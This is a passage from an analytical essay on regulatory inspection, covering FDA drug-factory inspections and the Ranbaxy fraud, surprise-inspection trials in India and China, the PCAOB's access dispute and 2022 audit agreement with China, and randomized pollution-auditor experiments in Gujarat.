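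The FDA was also short of investigators, especially those who could arrive quickly. In June 2024, four of the seven investigator posts in India and seven of the nine in China were vacant. Between the start of fiscal year 2022 and June 2024, the agency hired 105 investigators for its main pool of about 230 and lost the same number, which left it with many inexperienced staff. It carried out 1,065 drug inspections worldwide in fiscal year 2023, down from 1,671 in 2019.

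The pandemic created a backlog of inspections. The FDA carried out 305 drug inspections in India in fiscal year 2019 and nine in 2021. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022) found that more than 80% of the surveillance inspections planned for fiscal year 2022 were of factories that the FDA had never inspected or had not inspected for five years, up from 30% two years earlier. This left fewer visits for the other factories that the risk model ranked as most dangerous. GAO later reported that the FDA was using shorter inspections of low-risk factories to reduce the problem.

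### Ranbaxy's false records

Ranbaxy was India's largest drug company and a major supplier of generic drugs to the United States. In May 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. According to the International Business Times, three counts concerned adulterated drugs and four concerned false statements to the FDA. Under American law, a drug counts as adulterated if the maker did not follow good manufacturing practice, even if nobody can show that the pills are defective. HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013) put the criminal fine and forfeiture at $150 million and the civil settlement at $350 million.

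Much of the original evidence came from Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive who had worked on an internal review comparing the company's drug applications with the data behind them. The review revealed widespread fabrication. Thakur began writing to the FDA in 2005 and gave it internal information that a visiting investigator would have had little chance of finding. He also sued under a law that lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’* (Eban, 2013) reported that the court unsealed the suit on the day of the guilty plea. Thakur's share was about $48.6 million.

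After Thakur's first letters, FDA investigators found incomplete testing records and inadequate stability testing at Ranbaxy's factories. The agency then barred imports of more than 30 of the company's drugs, according to Medical Xpress (2013). Inspections produced evidence against Ranbaxy only after an insider had told the agency that the company's data were unreliable.

Stability tests measure whether a drug keeps its strength and purity until its expiry date, so a laboratory has to repeat them at intervals of several months. The records were hard to check because an investigator who spends a few days at a factory cannot watch earlier tests and has to rely on the written results. Ranbaxy ran some of these tests weeks or months after the dates it gave the FDA, and ran others on the same day or within a few days of each other when they should have been months apart.

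If a forged record looks exactly like a true one, an inspector cannot detect it just by reading it. In that case *r* in the detection formula is zero, and the chance of detection stays at zero however many records the inspector reads. To catch the forgery, the inspector needs something to compare it with, such as a sample that should be in the storeroom, a testing machine's log or an insider's account. The foremen's private production reports would have served the same purpose at Upper Big Branch.

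Regulators can also get around false records by testing the drugs themselves. In *Professors Say the FDA Should Resume Rate of Inspections*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, the researcher David Ridley recommends more testing. The FDA already tests some drugs, and Abdoo said that foreign-made ones had consistently met American standards, so Ridley overstates the gap when he says that the agency only inspects. Tests on a small sample can miss rare faults. If one vial in 1,000 is contaminated, a laboratory that tests 20 has only a 2% chance of finding a bad one.

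Falsification remains a problem. National Law Review's *At the Half* (2026) describes an FDA warning letter to a foreign testing laboratory that had systematically destroyed records and backdated documents. Drug companies hire such laboratories to test their products, so one dishonest laboratory can make the records of many factories unreliable.

### The trial in India

In June 2013, a month after Ranbaxy's guilty plea, Altaf Lal became head of the FDA's India office. Katherine Eban (2019), a journalist who spent years investigating generic drug makers, reports that Lal found companies helping to arrange investigators' travel and taking them shopping, golfing and to the Taj Mahal. Hotel staff passed on the investigators' itineraries, she writes, and executives at different companies shared the news in a WhatsApp group.

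Lal proposed ending the long advance notice for all inspections in India, and the FDA agreed in December 2013. From January 2014, the agency gave at most one business day's notice. One official handled all communication with visiting investigators and arranged their travel through the American embassy, because staff in the FDA's India office had leaked information to companies.

The FDA scheduled the first inspection, at a Ranbaxy factory in northern India, for a Monday in January 2014. The official feared the date had leaked, so he booked flights outside the FDA's usual system and sent the two investigators a day early. On Sunday morning they found dozens of workers preparing for the next day's visit by backdating training, cleaning and laboratory records. A notebook on one desk listed the documents the workers still had to forge. The investigators also found a sample preparation room full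 of flies. The FDA issued a warning letter and blocked the factory's drugs.

Ranbaxy had paid $500 million eight months earlier. It had agreed in 2011 to let a third party oversee its data, and in 2013 India's drug regulator had reviewed all its factories favourably. None of this had stopped the forgery. The factory was expecting investigators on Monday, so even the new secrecy would have failed if they had not changed the day.

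At another company, a sterile factory had perfect records of tests for microbes, but investigators found that the samples did not exist. An inspector who checked only the records would have missed this.

Eban reports that the share of inspections ending in the most serious result rose by almost 60% during the trial. If the factories were as bad as before and the FDA chose them in the same way, announced inspections would have been finding only about 63% (1/1.6) of the serious cases that short-notice inspections found.

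The true effect could be smaller than the trial suggests. Star Vision News quotes a congressional letter saying that the FDA chose factories for the trial because it suspected significant problems. If so, part of the increase came from visiting worse factories. The trial also had no comparison group of announced inspections in India over the same period. But the choice of factories cannot explain why workers were forging records on a Sunday for a Monday inspection. The trial is therefore good evidence that notice helped some companies deceive investigators, even if the size of the effect is uncertain.

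Eban says the trial ended in July 2015, while GAO says August. The FDA told GAO that the trial lacked a proper protocol and criteria for evaluation, and that the agency needed to analyse the results and the effects on its resources and on industry. It later told Congress that it had not completed a formal evaluation. JD Supra reports that Abdoo gave senators another explanation, that the FDA had always meant the trial to be limited. Eban suggests that the agency was under political pressure to approve more cheap generics. This seems possible, but she cites no document that gives it as the reason for ending the trial.

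The FDA was right that the trial was a poor experiment, but that was a better reason to add a comparison group than to go back to announcing routine inspections. The agency did keep one improvement by no longer involving factories in its travel arrangements. But until June 2020 its database had no field for whether an inspection was announced, so nobody could easily use its ordinary records to study the effect of advance notice.

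### Surprise inspections since 2022

In March 2022 the FDA began a second, much better designed trial in India and China. It plans to compare the costs and findings of about 250 inspections with at most 72 hours' notice and about 250 announced at least eight weeks ahead. By May 2024 it had started 110 of the short-notice inspections and 32 of the others.

The sample should be just large enough to confirm an effect like the one in the first trial. If 13% of announced inspections end in the most serious result, a 60% increase would raise that to about 21%, and 250 inspections of each kind would probably be enough to distinguish the difference from chance. An effect half as large could easily go unnoticed. The comparison will also be fair only if the two groups contain similar factories.

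The early visits suggest that wasted trips are a manageable problem. In the first phase in India, investigators arrived at one factory that had gone out of business and another that said it was not ready. Both times they inspected a different factory the next day. Staffing is a bigger problem, because the FDA sends two investigators on each unannounced inspection in the trial for safety, whereas one investigator carried out most past inspections.

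Without waiting for the results, the FDA announced on 6 May 2025 that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign factories making food, medicines and other medical products. Express Pharma's *What US FDA's new surprise foreign inspections plan means for India* quotes the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, as saying that foreign companies had enjoyed "a double standard". According to the announcement, the FDA found serious deficiencies abroad more than twice as often as at home, even though foreign companies had advance notice of inspections. The FDA also promised clearer rules on when inspectors must refuse hotels and transport from the companies they inspect.

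Some officials doubted that the agency had the staff for this. Daily Intake's *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025) reported anonymous complaints that recent job cuts had made it harder for inspection teams to keep up. In India, at least, the FDA has changed its practice quickly. News India Times reports that 87% of its inspections there were unannounced in the year to 31 March, up from 47% the year before.

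It is harder to tell whether investigators are finding more. Rediff's *Indian pharma companies see sharp drop in adverse USFDA findings in 2025* (2026) gives these results for Indian drug factories:

| Result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No action indicated | 158 (56%) | 109 (51%) |
| Voluntary action indicated | 106 (37%) | 92 (43%) |
| Official action indicated | 20 (7%) | 11 (5%) |
| Total | 284 | 212 |

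Investigators recorded some fault in 49% of inspections in 2025, up from 44%, but the share with serious faults fell slightly. There were so few serious cases that the fall could easily be due to chance. An analyst told Rediff that the FDA had already dealt with the weaker factories. Companies that expect surprise inspections may also keep their factories in better order, so a successful policy could lead to fewer findings.

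Other sources give different rates. *US FDA scrutiny threatens growth prospects of Indian drugmakers*, in the Financial Express, reports an estimate by the credit rating agency India Ratings that the share of inspections with serious findings fell from about 23% in 2014 to 11% in 2024, then rose to 17%. A letter to Makary published by Capitol Releases gives an Indian rate of 13% for fiscal year 2024. The sources may be counting different periods or types of inspection. The rate rose by more than half as surprise inspections became normal according to India Ratings' figures, much as in the first trial, but did not rise according to Rediff's.

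The second trial could settle the question, but the expansion may make it harder to finish. If the FDA carries out about 210 inspections a year in India and announces 13% of them, there will be fewer than 30 announced inspections a year to compare with the unannounced ones. Those may be unusual cases in which the agency had a particular reason to give notice.

In April 2026 the FDA also began a trial of one-day inspections at lower-risk sites. The FDA (2026) said it had completed about 46 across its programmes by late that month, and that most confirmed compliance. Short visits let it cover more sites, but an investigator with one day may find fewer faults.

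### Which investigator comes

The result of an inspection also depends on the investigator. In *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap*, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson (2011) found that differences among FDA investigators affected what they reported when they inspected drug factories. This matches the evidence from Florida's restaurants and American nuclear plants.

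More recent figures from a congressional committee suggest that FDA investigators can differ greatly in how often they find problems. New India Abroad reported in 2024 that two investigators had found no problems in any of their 24 combined inspections in India. A third found none in 20 of 23 inspections in China, but found problems in almost half of their inspections in the United States. By contrast, Sea and Job reported that 16 investigators had found problems in every one of more than 325 inspections in India.

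Luck is a less likely explanation for 24 clean results in a row than differences in investigators' skill or strictness, so a surprise visit by a lenient investigator may reveal very little. Even if half of all Indian factories deserved a clean result, the chance of that streak would be about one in 17 million. Three investigators with a reputation for thoroughness gave clean results in at most 9.5% of their Indian inspections. However, some investigators may have visited better factories than others, and the committee was looking for unusual records.

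*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) examined whether an investigator's findings at medical device factories, which the FDA also inspects, predict later product recalls. The findings predicted recalls when the investigator was new to the factory, but did so less well when the same person returned, probably because investigators grow complacent about places they know. The results may not carry over fully to drugs, but Jin and Lee found a similar pattern in restaurant inspections.

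This is a problem for the FDA's foreign offices. Investigators who live in India can reach a factory at short notice, but there are only seven posts, so they would soon be returning to the same factories. The FDA could rotate them, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with its resident inspectors, but it already struggles to fill the posts.

### When a factory refuses inspectors

Since 2012, American law has treated all drugs from a factory as adulterated if its owner or operator delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to let inspectors in. The FDA does not have to prove that the factory was hiding anything, so a company that obstructs an inspection to protect a trade secret faces the same penalty as one that does so to hide contaminated equipment.

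The rule suits the condition for deterrence well because investigators always know when somebody has refused to let them in, even though they may miss a fault inside the factory. The probability of detection is therefore 1, and the penalty only has to exceed what the company gains by keeping them out. Losing the whole American market will usually be enough for a factory that depends on it. The rule also covers delay, so a company takes a serious risk if it holds investigators at the gate while staff tidy up.

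Some factories refuse inspection anyway. Abdoo reported on 963 foreign factories that the FDA had never inspected as of December 2016. By the end of fiscal year 2019, the agency had inspected 496 and removed 361 from its list, mostly because they had closed, did not supply the United States or had registered by mistake. Another 52 refused inspection, 34 were in places that investigators could not reach, and 20 had shipped nothing to the United States. So nearly one in ten of the factories that the FDA inspected or tried to inspect refused. Some of those may have sold too little in the United States to care about losing the market.

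The threat is also weaker against a factory that is already under an import alert, since the FDA has blocked its drugs. In the second trial, the factory that told investigators it was not ready was under such an alert. The rule also doesn't help against a company that lets investigators in and shows them false records, as Ranbaxy did.

A foreign government can also obstruct inspections even when the factory does not refuse them, for example by keeping investigators out of the country. GAO reported that a new visa process and new Chinese laws on espionage and national security had slowed the second trial in China.

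## Audit firms in China: inspectors kept out by law until 2022

A government can keep foreign inspectors out even when the company would let them in. For more than a decade, China kept out the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American regulator of the firms that audit listed companies. The PCAOB uses the same inspection method in more than 50 countries and territories, but several governments have barred it at times. Researchers can therefore compare audit firms it could inspect with firms it couldn't. They can't make this comparison for American nuclear plants, because those plants all have resident inspectors.

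### What an audit firm does and what the board examines

A company whose shares trade on an American exchange must have an outside accounting firm audit its yearly accounts. The auditor tests a sample of the company's records and internal controls, then gives an opinion on whether the accounts contain material misstatements, meaning errors or frauds large enough to matter to an investor. The company pays for the audit, so the auditor has a reason not to challenge the company's accounts.

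Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The board answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. An audit firm anywhere in the world must register with the PCAOB before it can audit these companies, so registration works much like a licence. The board can fine a firm and bar individual auditors from this work.

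According to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), the PCAOB inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and smaller firms at least every three years. In 2024 it inspected 171 firms and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits. Inspectors pick many of these audits because they look risky, and others by methods that include random selection. They read the work papers, in which the auditor records what it tested and concluded, and interview the people who did the work. They class an audit as deficient if the firm gave its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

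Even with full access, inspectors see only the papers the auditor kept and whatever the company has published. They cannot question the company's managers or examine its books, so they can show that an auditor failed to check something but often cannot tell whether the accounts were wrong.

The public sees even less. A firm's quality control is its system for making sure its staff follow the standards. By law, the board must leave out of its published reports any criticisms of that system for a year. If the firm addresses them to the board's satisfaction in that time, they stay secret.

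### Audits with and without inspection access

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, studied foreign companies registered with the SEC. American law requires the PCAOB to inspect all their auditors, but some governments prohibited these inspections. He found that auditors the board could inspect did better audits than those it could not. Researchers cannot observe audit quality directly, so they use signs of it, such as how often auditors warn that a company may fail or how much managers seem to have adjusted profits.

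Countries that admit American inspectors may also have stricter courts or better-trained accountants, so their audits might have been better even without inspections. One way to address this problem is to look at when access began. *The Valuation Impact of PCAOB International Inspections on U.S. Multinational Corporations* uses 16 announcements between January 2011 and November 2017, in which the PCAOB reported agreements with foreign regulators that had previously kept it out. If a change follows access in country after country, on different dates, permanent differences between countries cannot explain it. But a government might have tightened its own rules at about the time it admitted the inspectors, and the effect of those rules would then be mistaken for an effect of inspections.

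In *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections*, Shroff (2019) asked whether inspections of auditors changed what the audited companies did. As an earlier draft, *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, explains, Shroff studied companies outside the United States that were not subject to American securities rules but used an auditor the PCAOB had inspected. A company listed in New York faces many American rules at once, and a researcher could easily mistake their effects for those of inspection. *CFO* reported that the sample covered 35 countries.

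Shroff matched these companies with similar ones and compared how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences. If new outside funding rises by 3% of assets in the first group and by 1.6% in the second over the same period, the estimated effect is 1.4% of assets. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as an economic boom, cancels out.

Shroff estimated that after an auditor received a report with no deficiencies, its clients raised extra outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets, probably because lenders and shareholders trusted the accounts more. This is evidence that investors value published inspection results, but it doesn't show that the accounts had become more accurate.

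Aobdia and Shroff (2020), in *Regulatory oversight and auditor market share*, compared auditors within the same country, who face the same courts and accounting rules. Auditors that the PCAOB had inspected gained 4% to 6% in market share. This is the best answer to the objection that differences between countries explain the results, although inspected firms may also differ from their local rivals, since they are the ones that attract clients with American listings. Market share also measures what clients want, and a client may want an inspected auditor's reputation more than a stricter audit.

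Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied clients not listed in the United States, across 55 countries. They found that a registered auditor's first inspection improved its audits beyond the effect of the threat of inspection. The deterrence condition would not predict this if auditors already knew their chances of being caught. The first visit may have made the threat more believable, or inspectors may have told auditors about faults they had missed.

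I find it hard to explain all of these results by differences between countries, so giving inspectors access probably improves audits. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the clearest numbers measure money and market share. We also can't tell from the studies how good audits in China were while the PCAOB was shut out.

### The secrecy dispute and the 2020 law

Most countries reached an agreement with American regulators after 2002, but China held out. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) traces the dispute. In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), citing national security, issued rules that limited American access to audit documents. The PCAOB signed a memorandum with China's finance ministry in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, but soon concluded that it was not getting enough access.

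The secrecy claim may have been sincere, since the auditor of a large state-owned company may well hold papers about government contracts or millions of customers. But the rule also hid bad audits, and without reading the papers, inspectors could not tell which ones the government had good reason to protect.

The audit firms had registered with the PCAOB, which required them to hand over their audit papers, but Chinese law forbade it. A fine would have punished them for obeying their own government and left the prohibition in place.

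Congress threatened the audited companies instead. Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, the PCAOB decides each year whether a foreign government is preventing it from inspecting fully. If it finds obstruction for three years in a row, the SEC must stop Americans from trading the shares of companies that used the affected auditors. The PCAOB first found obstruction in mainland China and Hong Kong in 2021, so the ban could have begun in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 200 Chinese companies worth some $1.3 trillion traded on American exchanges, and more than 30 registered Chinese firms audited them.

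The law has the same strength as the rule that treats drugs as adulterated if their factory refuses inspectors, because the regulator always knows when it has been refused. But the drug rule punishes the factory that refuses, while this law punished companies that might have done nothing wrong, to put pressure on their government. It would also have hurt American investors who owned the companies' shares.

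The law seems to have worked. The Congressional Research Service thought it had probably prompted China to negotiate, and the failure of the 2013 and 2016 attempts, which were made without such a threat, supports this. In December 2022 Congress cut the period from three years to two.

### The August 2022 agreement

On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with the CSRC and China's finance ministry. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) lists three main terms. The PCAOB alone would choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities. Its inspectors would see complete work papers with nothing blacked out, and could keep what they needed. They could also interview and take testimony from anyone who had worked on the audits.

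Neither government published the text, reportedly at China's request, and the two sides described it differently. After the first inspections, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (2022) gave its own account of them.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing audits | The PCAOB decides alone | Both sides plan inspections after "thorough communication and coordination" |
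| Seeing the papers | Complete and unredacted, with a "view only" procedure for sensitive information | The Chinese regulator passes them on, after "proper treatment" of some personal data |
| Interviews | Direct access to all the auditors' staff | Chinese officials take part and assist |

These accounts may be compatible. The PCAOB could choose the audits and then arrange dates with the CSRC, and the CSRC could hand over every page. I worry more about the interviews, because an accountant may be less frank with a Chinese official in the room, just as a drug factory worker may be less frank when the company supplies the interpreter.

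The PCAOB then tested the agreement by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, from September to November 2022. They inspected KPMG Huazhen, which is based in Beijing, and PwC's Hong Kong firm. According to Yiu's *US regulators complete inspection of US-listed Chinese firms’ audit records*, this was the first time China had let audit records leave the mainland for inspection.

The choice of audits made the inspections a demanding test. A second PCAOB *FACT SHEET* (2022), from December, says staff deliberately chose from the types of audit that China had previously put off limits, including those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. They began with five audits and added three during the inspections, one because a firm disclosed new information on the first day. The PCAOB also asked for documents to be transferred halfway through and at the end,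 to check that China would meet both deadlines.

The board reported that it had received everything it asked for, and on 15 December it withdrew its 2021 finding of obstruction. This is strong evidence that China did not openly refuse requests, but weaker evidence that nothing was missing, because inspectors cannot ask for a document they don't know exists. In remarks published by CCH, Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, was careful to say that China had complied "at least in 2022".

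### What the first inspections found

The PCAOB published both reports in May 2023. It reviewed four audits at each firm and found seven of the eight deficient.

| | KPMG Huazhen | PwC Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Audits the firm led | 30 | 3 |
| Audits in which it helped another firm | 77 | 27 |
| Audits reviewed | 4 | 4 |
| Audits deficient | 4 | 3 |

Some of the faults were basic. According to the PCAOB's *2022 Inspection KPMG Huazhen LLP* (2023), the firm listed one company's bookkeeping entries that matched the firm's own warning signs for fraud, then tested only some of them without a good reason for skipping the rest. In another audit, the lead auditor had told the firm to test how a company counted its stock, but it never tested the counting itself. In two of the four audits, the firm left relevant papers out of the final file, so even an inspector who could read the whole file would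 not have had a full record.

The PCAOB's *2022 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers* (2023) describes a similar weakness in the Hong Kong firm's work. The firm tested an automated control once and assumed that it worked the same way on several computer systems, without evidence that its client had set them all up alike.

Neither report identified an audit in which the auditor's opinion was incorrect. The accounts could still have been wrong, since the inspectors could not look at the companies' own books. KPMG Huazhen accepted the findings and told CNN (2023) that it had taken steps to deal with them.

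The inspectors chose audits they thought risky and concentrated on the parts most likely to contain faults, so their results do not show that seven-eighths of Chinese audits are deficient. The PCAOB warns that its selection is not necessarily representative. Even if it had drawn the audits at random, four per firm would be too few to estimate a firm's deficiency rate. If half of a firm's audits were deficient, all four in a random sample would be deficient about one time in 16. The difference between 100% at KPMG Huazhen and 75% at PwC Hong Kong is a single audit.

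There is also no earlier figure for either firm, because the PCAOB had never inspected them before. Erica Williams, then chair of the PCAOB, called the rates unacceptable but said they were in line with first inspections elsewhere. If so, the Chinese firms may have been no worse than other firms that had never been inspected, which would fit Fung and colleagues' finding that a first inspection improves audits.

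### Fines for cheating in training tests

The largest penalties that followed concerned cheating on internal training tests, not the seven deficient audits. On 30 November 2023 the PCAOB fined PwC Hong Kong $4 million and PwC China $3 million for failing to detect or prevent widespread sharing of test answers. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2023), both cases resulted directly from what its staff learned during the 2022 inspections. Reading audit files alone might not have revealed the cheating, so the cases illustrate how inspectors with wide access can find faults they were not looking for.

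The PCAOB also fined a smaller mainland firm, Shandong Haoxin, and four of its auditors a total of $940,000. They had falsified an audit report and passed off another firm's work as their own. The board barred the firm from taking new clients and made it pay for an independent monitor. Investigators built the case from documents and testimony they could not have obtained before the agreement.

The PCAOB's fine on PwC Hong Kong was 80 times its previous highest penalty on a firm based in China, which was $50,000. Access therefore raised both the probability of detection and the penalty, the two terms in the condition for deterrence.

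### Deficiency rates since the first inspections

By the end of 2023, the PCAOB had inspected firms that audited 99% of the market value of American-listed companies with auditors in mainland China or Hong Kong. Its later summaries group those auditors with firms from other countries:

| Share of reviewed audits that were deficient | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46% | 39% |
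| Foreign firms in global networks such as KPMG and PwC | 35% | 26% |
| Foreign firms outside the networks | 81% | 76% |
| Four largest American firms | 26% | 20% |

The table gives some idea of how high the first Chinese results were, but it cannot show whether Chinese audits have improved. The PCAOB inspects most foreign firms only once every three years, so the 2023 and 2024 figures cover different firms. Its staff attributed the general improvement partly to more training, closer supervision and more in-person work.

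Deficiency rates fell again for the largest American firms in 2025. At PwC's American firm, six of 64 reviewed audits were deficient, or about 9%, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the audit profession's view, treats the decline as real progress. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) estimates a one in 14,000 probability that chance explains the improvement at the four largest firms. But more lenient inspections would also lower the rates, and the PCAOB changed a great deal in 2025.

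### The board's position in late 2026

Williams left in July 2025, apparently at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. Canadian Accountant reports that a serious attempt to abolish the PCAOB failed and that the board then lost about 5% of its staff. The SEC (2026) approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million for the year, 9.4% less than in 2025. It also appointed a new chairman of the board, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the largest firms the board inspects.

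Logothetis wants to redesign the inspections. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* describes a possible move towards examining firms' quality control systems. This could help inspectors find the common cause of many bad audits, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tries to do when several findings at a plant are similar. But unless Congress changes the law, it would also shift attention to findings that the PCAOB must keep secret for at least a year. In June 2026 the board proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate those systems, according to *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (Corso, 2026).

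The PCAOB was still completing reports on Chinese firms shortly before Logothetis took over, including those dated 22 December 2025 on Da Hua, a mainland firm, and BDO's Hong Kong firm. Reports on such firms normally take about five months to publish, so inspectors probably still had access in mid-2025, but the reports do not show whether access has continued under the new leadership. *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) describes the board's reorganisation of its enforcement staff on 10 November 2026 into five units, one of them international.

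The agreement leaves a gap, because American audit firms sometimes have unregistered Chinese firms do part of their work. In December 2025 the PCAOB penalised an American firm for violations that included failing to supervise an unregistered Chinese firm properly. The board could act in this case because it had authority over the American firm.

The threat behind the agreement also remains. The PCAOB can find at any time that China is obstructing it again, and two years of such findings would now be enough for a trading ban. China's incentive to keep cooperating therefore depends on whether it believes a smaller board under new leadership would make that finding.

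## Industrial plants in Gujarat: experiments on auditors' pay and on inspection frequency

The American board inspects company auditors but still lets companies choose and pay them. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat similarly chose and paid their pollution auditors, and in 2009 the state's regulator let researchers change that arrangement at randomly chosen plants. The researchers also varied how often government inspectors visited. Random assignment makes the results easier to interpret than comparisons between countries or before and after a disaster.

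### How Gujarat checked its plants

A plant in Gujarat needs an environmental consent to operate, which works as a licence. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board enforces pollution limits at about 20,000 plants but has too few staff to inspect them all. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), farmers went to court in 1995 because the state had failed to stop factories dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court then ordered plants with high pollution potential to have a private auditor check them every year, in addition to the board's own inspections.

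The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the board. A plant that files no report risks closure and the loss of its water and electricity. An auditor who files a false report can lose the right to conduct audits. The court also barred audit firms from checking the same plant for more than three years in a row.

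Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but the full set of measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors who did all the work would have lost money, so many probably skipped some of it. Board officials thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review. Industry groups asked the court to scrap the audits because the board did not follow up on them.

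### A new way to hire and pay auditors

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement. The test covered 473 small and medium-sized plants, mostly textile makers, around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers put 233 plants under the new system and left 240 under the old one as a control group.

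Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the cost of an average audit and left a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to a random 20% of the sites, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew the chance that their work would be checked. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

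The parts of the system depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still attract business, whatever the back-checks found. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. And if the fee did not cover the cost of sampling, even an honest auditor could not afford to do it properly.

Auditors make many visits, so a 20% chance of a back-check on each one is a stronger threat than it sounds. If the chances are independent, an auditor who invents readings on ten visits has an 89% chance of at least one back-check. A single mismatch proves little because pollution varies from day to day, so the researchers averaged the differences over nine measures of water and air pollution before they ranked the auditors.

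### Readings just below the limit

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-check teams to some control plants without warning the auditors. This let them compare what auditors had reported under the old system with independent measurements.

The clearest evidence of false reporting came from particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gas, for which the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the control group reported 73% of plants as between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% as above it. The back-checks found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, probably because writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper for auditors than taking a sample, even at a plant that would have passed easily.

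If the readings had bunched below the limit for an innocent reason, the back-checks would have bunched there too. Plants might have saved money by cleaning up only as much as the law required, for example, or the government might have set the limit at a level that most plants already met.

Another possibility is that plants cleaned up for the auditor. They arranged audits in advance, so they could run their filters on the day and switch them off before the back-check. Some of the gap may come from this. But it can't be the main cause, because plants under the new system also knew the date, and there the gap was much smaller, though auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit:

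| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings within the limit for all pollutants, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Extra readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The new system thus cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, the figures imply that they reported about 35% of violations under the old system and 86% under the new one.

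Some audit firms worked under both the old and new systems at once, nine of them in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when they worked under the new rules. Because this compares the same firms under both systems, the difference can't be explained by better auditors volunteering for the new one. So the old system's problem was mostly its incentives, and the board did not need to find more honest or more skilled auditors.

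Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part of the package separately, but they do have some evidence on the bonus. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary) just when accuracy began to affect pay, while reports from the control plants stayed flat. This evidence is weaker than the main result because something else could have changed at the same time.

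### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mainly because water pollution fell. Air pollution did not change significantly. J-PAL, the research network that helped run the experiment, describes the result in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, which hides this difference.

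The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Pollution fell mostly at the dirtiest plants, which often remained over the limit. The board's files suggest this was because plants had little to fear from an honest auditor unless they were extremely dirty. When the board's inspectors found readings less than 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the electricity, compared with over 70% for readings more than ten times the limit.

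The average also depends on a few control plants with very high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue that the high readings are real, since those plants had records of violations and other samples from them were dirty too. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, though the cost figure excludes running pollution control equipment.

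Under both systems, around 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, despite the threat of closure, so honest auditing could not help with them. Some had grounds to think that the rule did not cover them. Others seem to have been very dirty plants that preferred risking a penalty to submitting a bad report.

### Twice as many inspections

The same researchers ran a experiment on the board's own inspectors at the same time. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes how the board raised inspections at randomly chosen plants to at least the required frequency, which roughly doubled the number of visits. The board normally decided where to send inspectors, but it had to allocate the extra visits at random.

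Inspectors made more visits and issued more citations, yet average pollution hardly changed and plants became only slightly more compliant. The researchers attribute this to the extra inspections going to the wrong plants.

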